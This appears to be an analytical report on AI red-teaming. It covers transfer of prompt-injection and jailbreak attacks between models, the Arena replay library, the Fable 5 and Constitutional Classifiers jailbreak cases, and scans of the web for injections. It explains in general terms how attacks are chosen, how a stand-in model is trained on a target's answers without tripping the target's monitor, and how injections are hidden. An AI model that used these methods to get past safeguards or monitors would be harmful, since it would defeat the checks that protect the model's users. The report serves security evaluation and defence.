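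Patching has a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, and the rate of completed attacks fell from 87% and 92% to 0% on the two kinds of agent. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 77% and 39%. They don't report what happened when an attacker adapted to the retrained detector, so the result shows that a patch can stop known pages, but not how long the protection would last.

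Bans also don't stop attackers from practising elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues included an attacker who never queries the target, but develops pages against one agent and uses them unchanged on another built on a different model. Pages that had worked reliably on the first agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on the second, against every defence tested. Both agents had the same defence, though, so the attacker needed a copy of it to practise on. An outsider might get one by buying the same email agent the company uses.

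## Do attacks found on one model work on another?

An outsider who can't get a copy of the company's email agent has to practise on something similar, perhaps a free model on their own computer, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Testers also rely on transfer when they replay attacks that broke earlier models, which takes much less time and skill than writing new ones for every new model.

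### The Arena's rerun experiment

After the Arena closed, Dziemian and colleagues built a library from its successful attacks, taking at most nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. They then replayed all 2,679 attacks, once per model, on the 13 contest models and two others, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. (Four models that can't read images got only the 2,449 attacks that don't require it.)

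How often an attack worked depended heavily on which model it had broken in the contest.

| Model the attacks had broken | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (same model again) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 in total | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
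| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

According to CAISI, attacks found on robust models tended to work on weaker ones, "but not the other way around". That is slightly too strong, since some attacks found on Sonnet and the GPT models did work on Opus. The success rates for attacks found on Opus are also based on only 44 attacks, so each has a margin of error of up to 15 points. But even the lowest of these rates, 44%, is far above the success rate of attacks from any other model against Opus.

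### Why attacks on resistant models carry further

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that most models share this weakness. Attacks on vulnerable models can rely on simpler tricks, which stronger models have learned to resist.

A simpler explanation, which needs no shared weakness, is that attacks differ only in strength, models differ only in resistance, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Any attack that breaks Opus would then also break the weaker models, but most of the attacks that work on those models would fail against Opus. In the contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so about 6% of the attacks that broke Gemini (0.5/8.5) should also break Opus. The actual figure was below 10%, which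 is consistent with this explanation.

Attacks succeeded less often against Qwen than against Gemini in the contest, so by the same reasoning at least 16 of the 276 attacks on Qwen should have broken Opus. None did, although eight should have worked even if half of those 16 had failed by bad luck on the replay. This favours the idea that attacks on weak and strong models differ in kind.

However, the selection of attacks could also explain this result. Because of the limit of nine attacks per scenario, scenarios in which Opus never failed count about as much as easy ones. Entrants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those may be scenarios in which any model is easy to fool. If so, the 44 attacks worked well on other models partly because they came from easy scenarios. Comparing attacks found on different models within the same scenario would test this, but Dziemian and colleagues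 don't report that comparison.

Uneven effort is a weaker objection. Gemini received about 60% more attempts than Opus, which could explain why the library has more attacks on Gemini but not why each attack on Opus works on so many other models. The attackers' skill may matter more. If only the best entrants broke Opus, their attacks may work on more models because of that skill, regardless of which model they targeted.

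Entrants could also copy a working attack from one model to another during the contest. If someone broke Gemini and then broke Opus with the same text, the resulting Opus attack was already known to work on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates only within the same model and scenario, and they acknowledge that copying may inflate transfer. Copying could account for part of the 44–81%, but it can't explain the zero for Qwen's attacks on Opus, because it would raise that rate too.

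The cause is therefore still uncertain, but the pattern is strong enough to be useful. Testers who want to use old attacks to find weaknesses in a new model should start with the attacks that broke the most resistant models.

### Attacks that fail the second time

Up to half of the attacks that had broken the Claude and GPT models failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same attack can work once and fail the next time.

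A single recorded success can therefore come from a weak attack that got lucky. Suppose that entrants submit 980 texts with a 1% chance of success each and 20 with a 50% chance. They can expect about ten successes from each group, and the record can't tell the two groups apart. If p is an attack's chance of success on each try, the expected success rate when the recorded successes are repeated is

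(average of p²) / (average of p)

taken over all the original texts. Here that is about 26%. The record proves that each of the 20 breaks is possible, but an attacker who picked one at random would usually fail.

The same randomness affects every figure for transfer, because Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack only once per model. With one try, we can't tell whether a 44% transfer rate means that every attack has a 44% chance of working on the new model, or that 44% of the attacks always work and the rest never do. Sending the same attack five times would give a 94% chance of at least one success in the first case, but wouldn't help in the second.

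Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, reduce this problem by collecting ten responses to each prompt. They score each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it is, then treat the average as the jailbreak's strength and the highest score as its success. They also warn that weak automated judges overstate transfer because they often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

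### Rankings and rates

Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the replay, as it had been in the contest. About 67 of the attacks (2.5%) worked on it, and at least 22 of those were in the library because they had already broken Opus. Without the attacks first found on Opus, the rate would be at most 1.7%. The other Claude models, Grok 4 and the GPT models again did better than most of the rest.

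The order changed among the weakest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest in the contest, but the replayed attacks worked on it less often (45%) than on Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Part of the reason may be that Gemini did unusually badly as a computer-use agent, where 16.2% of contest attempts against it succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it was a tool-using agent. The contest gave more weight to the scenarios that entrants attacked most often, whereas the library's limit of nine spread the weight more evenly.

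Gemini failed 17 times as often as Opus in the contest and 18 times as often in the replay, but the two tests ranked Gemini and Qwen in opposite orders. Large differences in resistance seem to hold when the test changes, while small ones may not. This is only modest support for such rankings, though, because the same entrants wrote the attacks used in both tests.

A model's failure rate on one set of attacks does not hold for another. Opus failed against 0.5% of contest attempts, 2.5% of the attacks in the library, none of the attacks found on Qwen and at least half of those found on Opus itself. A library split equally between attacks found on Opus and attacks found on Qwen would give Opus a failure rate of at least 25%. In the actual library, only 1.6% of the attacks were found on Opus, and 35% were found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen, so Opus's low failure rate partly reflects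 which attacks the library contained.

### Universal attacks and the 2025 contest

Some attacks needed only small changes to work across several scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical texts that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest is the family of 63 attacks described earlier. The other four contain 6 to 19 attacks, and each family worked on between five and nine models. The four most widely applicable families each came from one person, while nine people contributed to the fifth, perhaps because they all knew the same published technique.

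A library with thousands of entries may therefore contain far fewer distinct attack ideas. A developer who trains a model to recognise the largest family removes 63 successes at once, which can make the model's security seem to have improved much more than it has.

Universal attacks also weaken the protection a second model provides. Suppose the company has another developer's model check everything its email agent does, and each model fails against 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both models, but if the same attacks fool both, 5% do, and the second model adds no protection.

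The 2025 agent contest showed the same general pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks that succeeded on the more robust models were the most likely to work on others, and that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses. One template succeeded on 58% of the target behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is from a different developer. Zou says in a talk about the contest, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that 15–50% of attacks transfer. The two contests are not fully independent evidence, because Gray Swan ran both and let entrants try their attacks on many models.

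Gray Swan also turned the 2025 results into a library of 4,700 attacks and replayed them on 19 models. Trying one attack per behaviour succeeded for 20% to 60% of behaviours, and trying ten succeeded for nearly all of them on most models. The 19 included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. This is good evidence that a recent library can expose weaknesses in models that weren't used to build it, at least if they are of the same generation.

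### Rehearsing on a substitute

Unlike contest entrants, an attacker rehearsing on a substitute can't try the attack on the target itself, so they need to choose a substitute that resembles it. Angell and colleagues studied which substitutes do, using 20 open models (models anyone can download) and 10,329 jailbreak prompts.

To compare two models, they fed both 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which ones each model represented in similar ways internally. For every prompt they listed its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, and then calculated

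similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either

A jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted well whether it would work on a very similar model, but for dissimilar models the prediction was sometimes good and sometimes poor. This supports Dziemian and colleagues' suggestion that models share weaknesses. However, a single scale of strength doesn't fully describe transfer, because transfer depends on the particular pair of models.

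Angell and colleagues then made substitutes more like their targets by training them on the targets' answers to harmless questions. The largest gain in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks carried over better, including new jailbreaks developed on the altered substitute. This training required no harmful requests to the target, so a monitor that looks for such requests would not have detected it, although 52,000 questions from one account might attract attention. All the targets were open models without separate filters, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against a commercial service.

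Results for closed models vary widely with the method. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven methods that developed jailbreaks on the small open model Qwen3-8B. The least successful method worked 2.0% of the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most successful was the paper's own, at 64.0% and 71.3%, and the runner-up reached 50% and 52%. A tester who tried only the weakest method would have concluded that practising on an open model was nearly useless.

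Success also depends on the target model. *JailBound* (2026) replayed prompts developed on another open Qwen model and found that they worked least often on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, more often on Gemini models, and most often on several open models. It also found that fitting an attack too closely to the substitute model can make it less effective on others. Prompts from the search branch that pushed hardest for success on the substitute worked 48.4% of the time on a larger Qwen model, compared with 64.6% for prompts from the other branch.

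An attacker who learns which model the company's email agent runs on can address that model by name, which barely helped in the AgentDojo experiments. The attacker also learns what to practise on. For models that handle both images and text, *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) reports that carefully chosen substitutes, some of them open models from the target's own developer, worked better than random ones.

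The attacker has an even greater advantage if the company built its agent by further training a public model. *One Leak Away* (2025) used only the public model to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a further-trained version, and was right at least about 75% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how many jailbreaks carry over, since always guessing "yes" would be 75% accurate if three in four did.

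### What a library of old attacks can say about a new system

Attack libraries become less effective as models improve. Of the replayed Arena attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, less than 1% of attacks worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Some of that improvement may come from training on the attacks.

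A score that low is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks. Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon as an attacker, with up to 320 queries per scenario. It broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90 of 100 scenarios and another copy of itself in 34. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1%, because the scenarios differed and Google's outer filters were off. But in a separate test with those filters on, an attacker built on a less capable model broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries.

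Browser agents show similar progress against old attacks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested current models on a published set of deceptive pop-ups, a type of attack that had fooled an older agent 86% of the time. Only one of 30 attempts got an agent to take any step towards the attacker's goal. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be about 17%, and the paper did not test pop-ups rewritten for the new models.

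Public attacks can be a particularly poor sample. Gray Swan released 95 attacks from the Arena that had all worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. A developer who replays them on a closed model and sees none succeed learns almost nothing, because Gray Swan chose attacks that fail on such models. The attacks can still show differences between weaker systems. *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity work, warns that the 95 are not representative but uses 89 of them for a comparison. Even behind a filter, the model requested the attacker's chosen action in 10 cases, more than an ordinary small Qwen model did.

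For the company with the email agent, any attack that succeeds in a replay is worth investigating. Repeating the same attacks after each update takes little work and can show whether an old weakness has returned. The replay can also help the company choose between two agents if neither developer has trained on the attacks and the difference in success rates is large, but it can't show how often new attacks would succeed against either agent.

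## What happened when tested systems met outside attackers?

A system's record after release might show how often new attacks will succeed, which replaying old ones can't. The ideal study would measure how well testers did against one AI system under fixed rules, then count how often criminals broke the same version in use. No published study seems to have done this. The comparison by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI followed models past release, but it concerned ordinary users. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 214,271 attempts to break language models, all by players on a practice platform called Crucible.

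The remaining evidence is a few cases in which outsiders attacked a system that its developer had already tested, and some scans of the web for hidden instructions. Most of the outsiders were researchers or well-known jailbreakers who reported what they found, and criminals may be less skilled or more patient than they are.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, which here meant a method that unblocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic warned at release that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

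Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to a few partners for defensive work. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that divert sensitive requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Shortly afterwards, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals and that the separate classifiers still worked. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It reviewed recent usage and found no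 sign that anyone had extracted dangerous material. Anthropic was assessing its own product and reached these conclusions within days.

0DIN, a firm that pays researchers for jailbreaks and offers a scanning tool, tried its collection of known jailbreaks on the new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall doesn't give the size of the collection, define "worked" or say whether any of the 11 produced something dangerous. 0DIN lost access before it finished testing, which may explain part of the drop from 91 to 11. If the 11 were all narrow, the count is consistent with the earlier finding of no universal jailbreak.

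Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. (Hall blames Pliny's jailbreak for the shutdown, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to the Amazon report.)

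Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday coding, and users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

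### How serious was Amazon's bypass?

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore calls the case borderline and says it involved only routine defensive work.

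The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's particular results were of little use to criminals, but it is weaker evidence about the technique. A method that gets past the classifier on easy code might also work on difficult code, where Fable 5 could find flaws that weaker models would miss. The comparison can't rule this out because it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

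The exploit code also makes the case hard to describe as borderline, because exploit development is on Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that standard, the classifiers failed at one of their main functions, even if the result did no harm.

The government has explained itself less fully. Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials described the problem and Anthropic didn't think it needed fixing, but neither side has published enough to check.

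The negotiations also covered more than the one bypass. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. Both opinions favour Anthropic, but Anthropic showed Moussouris the report and is the source for CAISI's view.

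### Was the test wrong?

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. It designed its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, leaving what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious kind. Anthropic rates every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

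The testers' main result was about universal jailbreaks, and no outsider seems to have contradicted it that month. Much of the public argument was about the broader question of whether anyone could jailbreak Fable 5 at all. Anthropic had already said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

This gap would matter to the company with the email agent. Suppose the vendor reports that thousands of hours of testing produced no universal injection. The company wants to know whether a thief could use one invoice to make the agent leak one contract, which would take only a narrow attack.

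The case is also a weak test of the prediction. The public had Fable 5 for about three days before the shutdown, which gave outsiders little time to find a universal jailbreak. The warning about narrow jailbreaks was almost certain to come true because it included no number, so anything from one to a thousand in the first month would have fitted it. A forecast of how many hours outsiders would need to unblock a named behaviour would have been more useful because it could have turned out wrong.

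### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria.

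| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort and prompting skill needed to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
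| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it.

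If weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, the bypass added no capability and rates CJS-0, whatever its other scores. The government could still dispute that, but the argument would be about one score, and both sides could examine the evidence.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have given attackers something valuable, assuming no other tool could find it then. A model that finds it today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner detects it.

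Developers could use such a scale to publish a score for the most severe jailbreak that testers found, then score outsiders' later jailbreaks in the same way. But a technique scores zero for discoverability while a tester keeps it confidential, and gets full marks if an outsider later publishes it. The higher score would wrongly suggest that the test had missed something worse. A fair comparison would leave out discoverability and measure capability gain against the tools available on one fixed date.

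Even then, the scale grades only jailbreaks that somebody has already found. It helps define what counts as a failure in P(S, a, k, t, n), the break probability introduced earlier, but we can't estimate that probability from the scale alone. A developer would also have to report how many people looked for jailbreaks, for how long and with what knowledge.

### A bounty and a public demonstration

An earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, allows a closer comparison because outsiders attacked two versions of it. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, had Claude generate training examples from it, and used them to train classifiers that screen both questions and answers. Invited jailbreakers attacked a prototype, and in February 2025 anyone could attack a later version. The details below come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

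| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype that refused too many harmless questions | Later version |
| Task | Ten forbidden questions | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Active entrants | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Top prize for a universal jailbreak | $15,000 | $20,000 |
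| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

At first sight the bounty failed to predict the demonstration. But if universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of λ per hour of effort, the chance of finding none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The chance of finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours falls below 5% only when λ, the average rate of success, is above about one per 1,000 hours. The bounty's result of zero was therefore compatible with an average of up to 3.7 universal jailbreaks in the 3,700 hours of the demonstration, where entrants found one. If the two systems had been equally hard to break and the combined 6,700 hours had contained exactly one success, there would have been a 55% chance of it occurring in the demonstration. The results are therefore hardly evidence that one system was harder to break than the other.

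For the same reason, Fable 5's true rate of universal jailbreaks remained uncertain even though the test found none. If "thousands of hours" means 3,000, the rate could have been anywhere from close to zero to one per 1,000 hours. At the higher rate, 500 outsiders working eight hours each would have found four universal jailbreaks on average.

However, Anthropic had loosened the later version of the classifiers so that it refused fewer harmless questions. Anthropic considers it about as robust as the prototype, based on a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers and 86% without them. But those prompts were static, so the test didn't measure how well either version would resist people who learn from each refusal. Eight questions may also be easier to clear than ten. The demonstration's one success could have come from any of these differences,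 or from luck.

Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, which suggests that learning mattered. A five-day demonstration would have recorded no complete success, much as a 25-round test would have missed every failure in the long campaigns by Deep and colleagues. The timing also means that the formula's constant rate is too simple, because attackers can achieve more in an hour late in a campaign than in an hour at the start. Prizes may also have contributed, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day.

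Of the four entrants who cleared every question, Anthropic credited one with a universal jailbreak and classed another as borderline, partly because that entrant had supplied pieces of one answer. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their jailbreaks didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Someone trying to make a weapon would hardly care about that distinction and would count all four as successes. Willison had already criticised the bounty for setting a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a method that works on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap.

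Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Entrants learned immediately from an automated judge whether an answer contained enough detail, while a real attacker would have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and patch the weaknesses. But a real attacker would have more than seven days.

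The count also depends on the judge's rule. In the demonstration, Claude compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper on the method of the same name, includes instructions for a judge that checks whether an answer covers a minimum number of topics on a list. A short, accurate answer might pass under one rule and fail under the other. The demonstration's judge seems to have made few plain errors, since Anthropic estimates that correcting them would have changed 0.26% of its verdicts.

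In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They report that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no attack that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. The new system may well be stronger, but 1,700 hours without such an attack are weaker evidence than 3,000. By the earlier formula, the true rate could still be as high as about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours.

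Hours of human effort may also be becoming outdated as a measure of a system's defenses. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Thousands of hours of testing by people are weak evidence of how a system would fare against an attacker who runs such a program overnight.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says his team, which has tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic, found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it tested, although stronger safeguards had made them much harder to find.

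OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with what the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the company's most robust safeguards yet. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarises the system card, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model worse at them. OpenAI says it reproduced the reported attacks and dealt with them.

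The public learned of those findings from the developer. AISI's own list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, includes none on Sol's safeguards. AISI did publish a report on an incident in tests that included Sol, but it covers what AI agents did unprompted. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for those tests, so the tests don't measure how hard the classifiers are to bypass.

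AISI's result for Sol is best read as a measure of what a well-informed expert can do, because AISI had extensive inside information about Sol's defences that an ordinary attacker would lack. AISI also helped to test Fable 5, and nobody found a universal jailbreak there in thousands of hours. The gap is so large that it probably reflects some real difference in the safeguards. But the results are not a sound basis for ranking the two models, because there is no public account of what AISI knew about Fable 5's defences.

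Fixing the reported attacks doesn't show that the next one will take longer to find, either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI had also broken an earlier model, GPT-5.5, with a universal jailbreak that took six hours to develop, and that AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix. If OpenAI was repairing Sol's safeguards between rounds, AISI's success in every round suggests that each repair stopped particular jailbreaks without making new ones much harder to find.

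### Hidden instructions on the live web

None of these cases involves a known criminal. Scans of the web come closer to showing what uninvited attackers do. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by hand. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections.

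Few of the injections look criminal. Over 8,000 are meant to make the model produce garbage. The most common one, with 3,504 copies, is a request for random numbers. Thousands more are instructions to AI systems not to reuse a page's content, or attempts to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 promote a product, a website or a job candidate. Only 13, fewer than one in a thousand, are attempts to steal information, mostly by asking for the system prompt.

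The injections show few signs that the people who wrote them had studied a particular target. Only 54 templates account for 95% of them, and 99% of the injections tell the model to drop its task and do something else. Two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. This is consistent with people pasting in a text and leaving it, rather than revising it repeatedly.

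Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections work by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, each in four formats. Closed models, such as the GPT family, followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of runs (5 of 800), and small open models did so in 4.2%. Plain text was the riskiest format, with small models obeying 8% of the time. It removes the code that shows an instruction was hidden. An attacker who learned that the company's email agent converts messages to plain text would know that its model can't use those clues.

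The 0.6% success rate in the summarising test is close to the Arena's 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the Arena's goal was much harder to reach. An injection in the summarising test succeeded if the model merely switched to German as instructed. Since so few injections achieved even that, those found on the web are probably much weaker than the Arena entrants' attacks. The models were also only writing summaries and couldn't send mail or delete files, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how often attacks on agents succeed.

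Google scanned several monthly versions of the same web archive and reached a similar view of attackers' skill. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a few attempts at data theft. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no starting number, so the increase could be a few pages or a few thousand.

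Both scans searched for known phrases, so they were more likely to find crude attacks and would miss an injection in unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a hostile site could also show its injection only to AI agents and serve everyone else a clean page. They mention a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks of disguised and changing injections in its own traffic data, so some attackers already use more sophisticated methods than those found in the archive.

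Based on the scans, most hostile text that an agent meets on public pages will probably be generic, and most of it will probably fail. Neither scan supports that forecast for the company's email agent, because web archives don't contain private mail, such as a hostile invoice written for one company.

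## How can a test be built to predict a prepared attacker?

A bank that hires hackers to test its defences has much the same problem as the company with the email agent. The testers have weeks, while a criminal may have prepared for months. Security firms have several ways to compensate for the testers' shorter preparation, and some of these would work for AI systems.

### Giving testers a head start

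Security testers classify their work by what the tester knows at the start. In a black-box test, the tester knows only what any outsider could find out. In a white-box test, the tester also gets the system's design and often its source code. A grey-box test falls in between. An assumed-breach test skips the break-in. The client might give the tester an employee's password and see how far the tester gets.

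An assumed-breach test of the email agent would start with the agent already following a hostile instruction, and would measure how often an attacker reaches the goal from there. If the agent obeys one hostile email in 200, a tester working from outside has to send about 20,000 emails to see it obey 100 times. An assumed-breach test gets 100 such cases from 100 runs, but testers still have to measure separately how often the agent obeys.

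Threat-led testing starts with research on the target. The European Central Bank (ECB) describes one version in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Specialists study a bank as an attacker would, collecting leaked passwords, lookalike web domains and staff posts on social media. They use this research to write at least three attack scenarios. Testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small group at the bank, which excludes its defenders, knows about the test.

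The ECB accepts that even these testers can't match criminals who ignore the law and have months to prepare. A bank may therefore give the testers inside information, as long as an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and no legal limits. If the testers get stuck, the bank can also give them a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network, so they can go on to the next stage.

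A leg-up saves time, but if the bank grants access after six weeks, a forecaster can't learn whether an attacker would have got in during the seventh week or never. The ECB also says the test has no pass or fail. TIBER-EU is a good model of realistic preparation, but one bank's test every three years doesn't produce a success rate that anyone could compare with later break-ins.

### Do testers and attackers find the same flaws?

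Fixing the flaws that testers find stops a prepared attacker only if the attacker relies on the same flaws. Two studies of ordinary software measured how often separate people find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about). According to CyberScoop, other people had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. At that rate, an attacker with such a collection could still use about 94% of it after a year.

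Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the collection is small and may be unusual. The count would also miss a flaw that another secretive group found and kept quiet about, because Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a slide presentation of the study, counts a flaw only if somebody else both finds and discloses it.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. In its data, 12.7% of flaws had more than one finder. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones, so even for Android, most flaws had only one known finder. For both products, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. These figures are revised; *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the first published version.

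The figures may not carry over to language models, partly because it is harder to tell whether two people have found the same flaw. A software flaw is usually in a particular piece of code, but two jailbreaks may share no words and still exploit the same weakness in how a model follows instructions. Counting exact wordings would therefore show almost no overlap between what testers and attackers find, while counting general techniques would show a great deal.

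A small code change often removes a software flaw for good, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. If a developer blocks one wording, the next attacker can still exploit the underlying weakness in another way. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend recording each class of weakness separately from the particular attacks that exploit it.

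If testers and attackers tend to find the same classes of attack, AI tests could be better than software tests at predicting what kind of attack will work. But fixing the attacks found in an AI test would do less to stop new ones than fixing the flaws found in a software test.

### A trial on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The target was ordinary software, so the trial provides little evidence about how secure AI systems are, but it is useful for deciding how to test them. Each professional got $2,000, a student's account on the network and up to ten hours of working time over four days.

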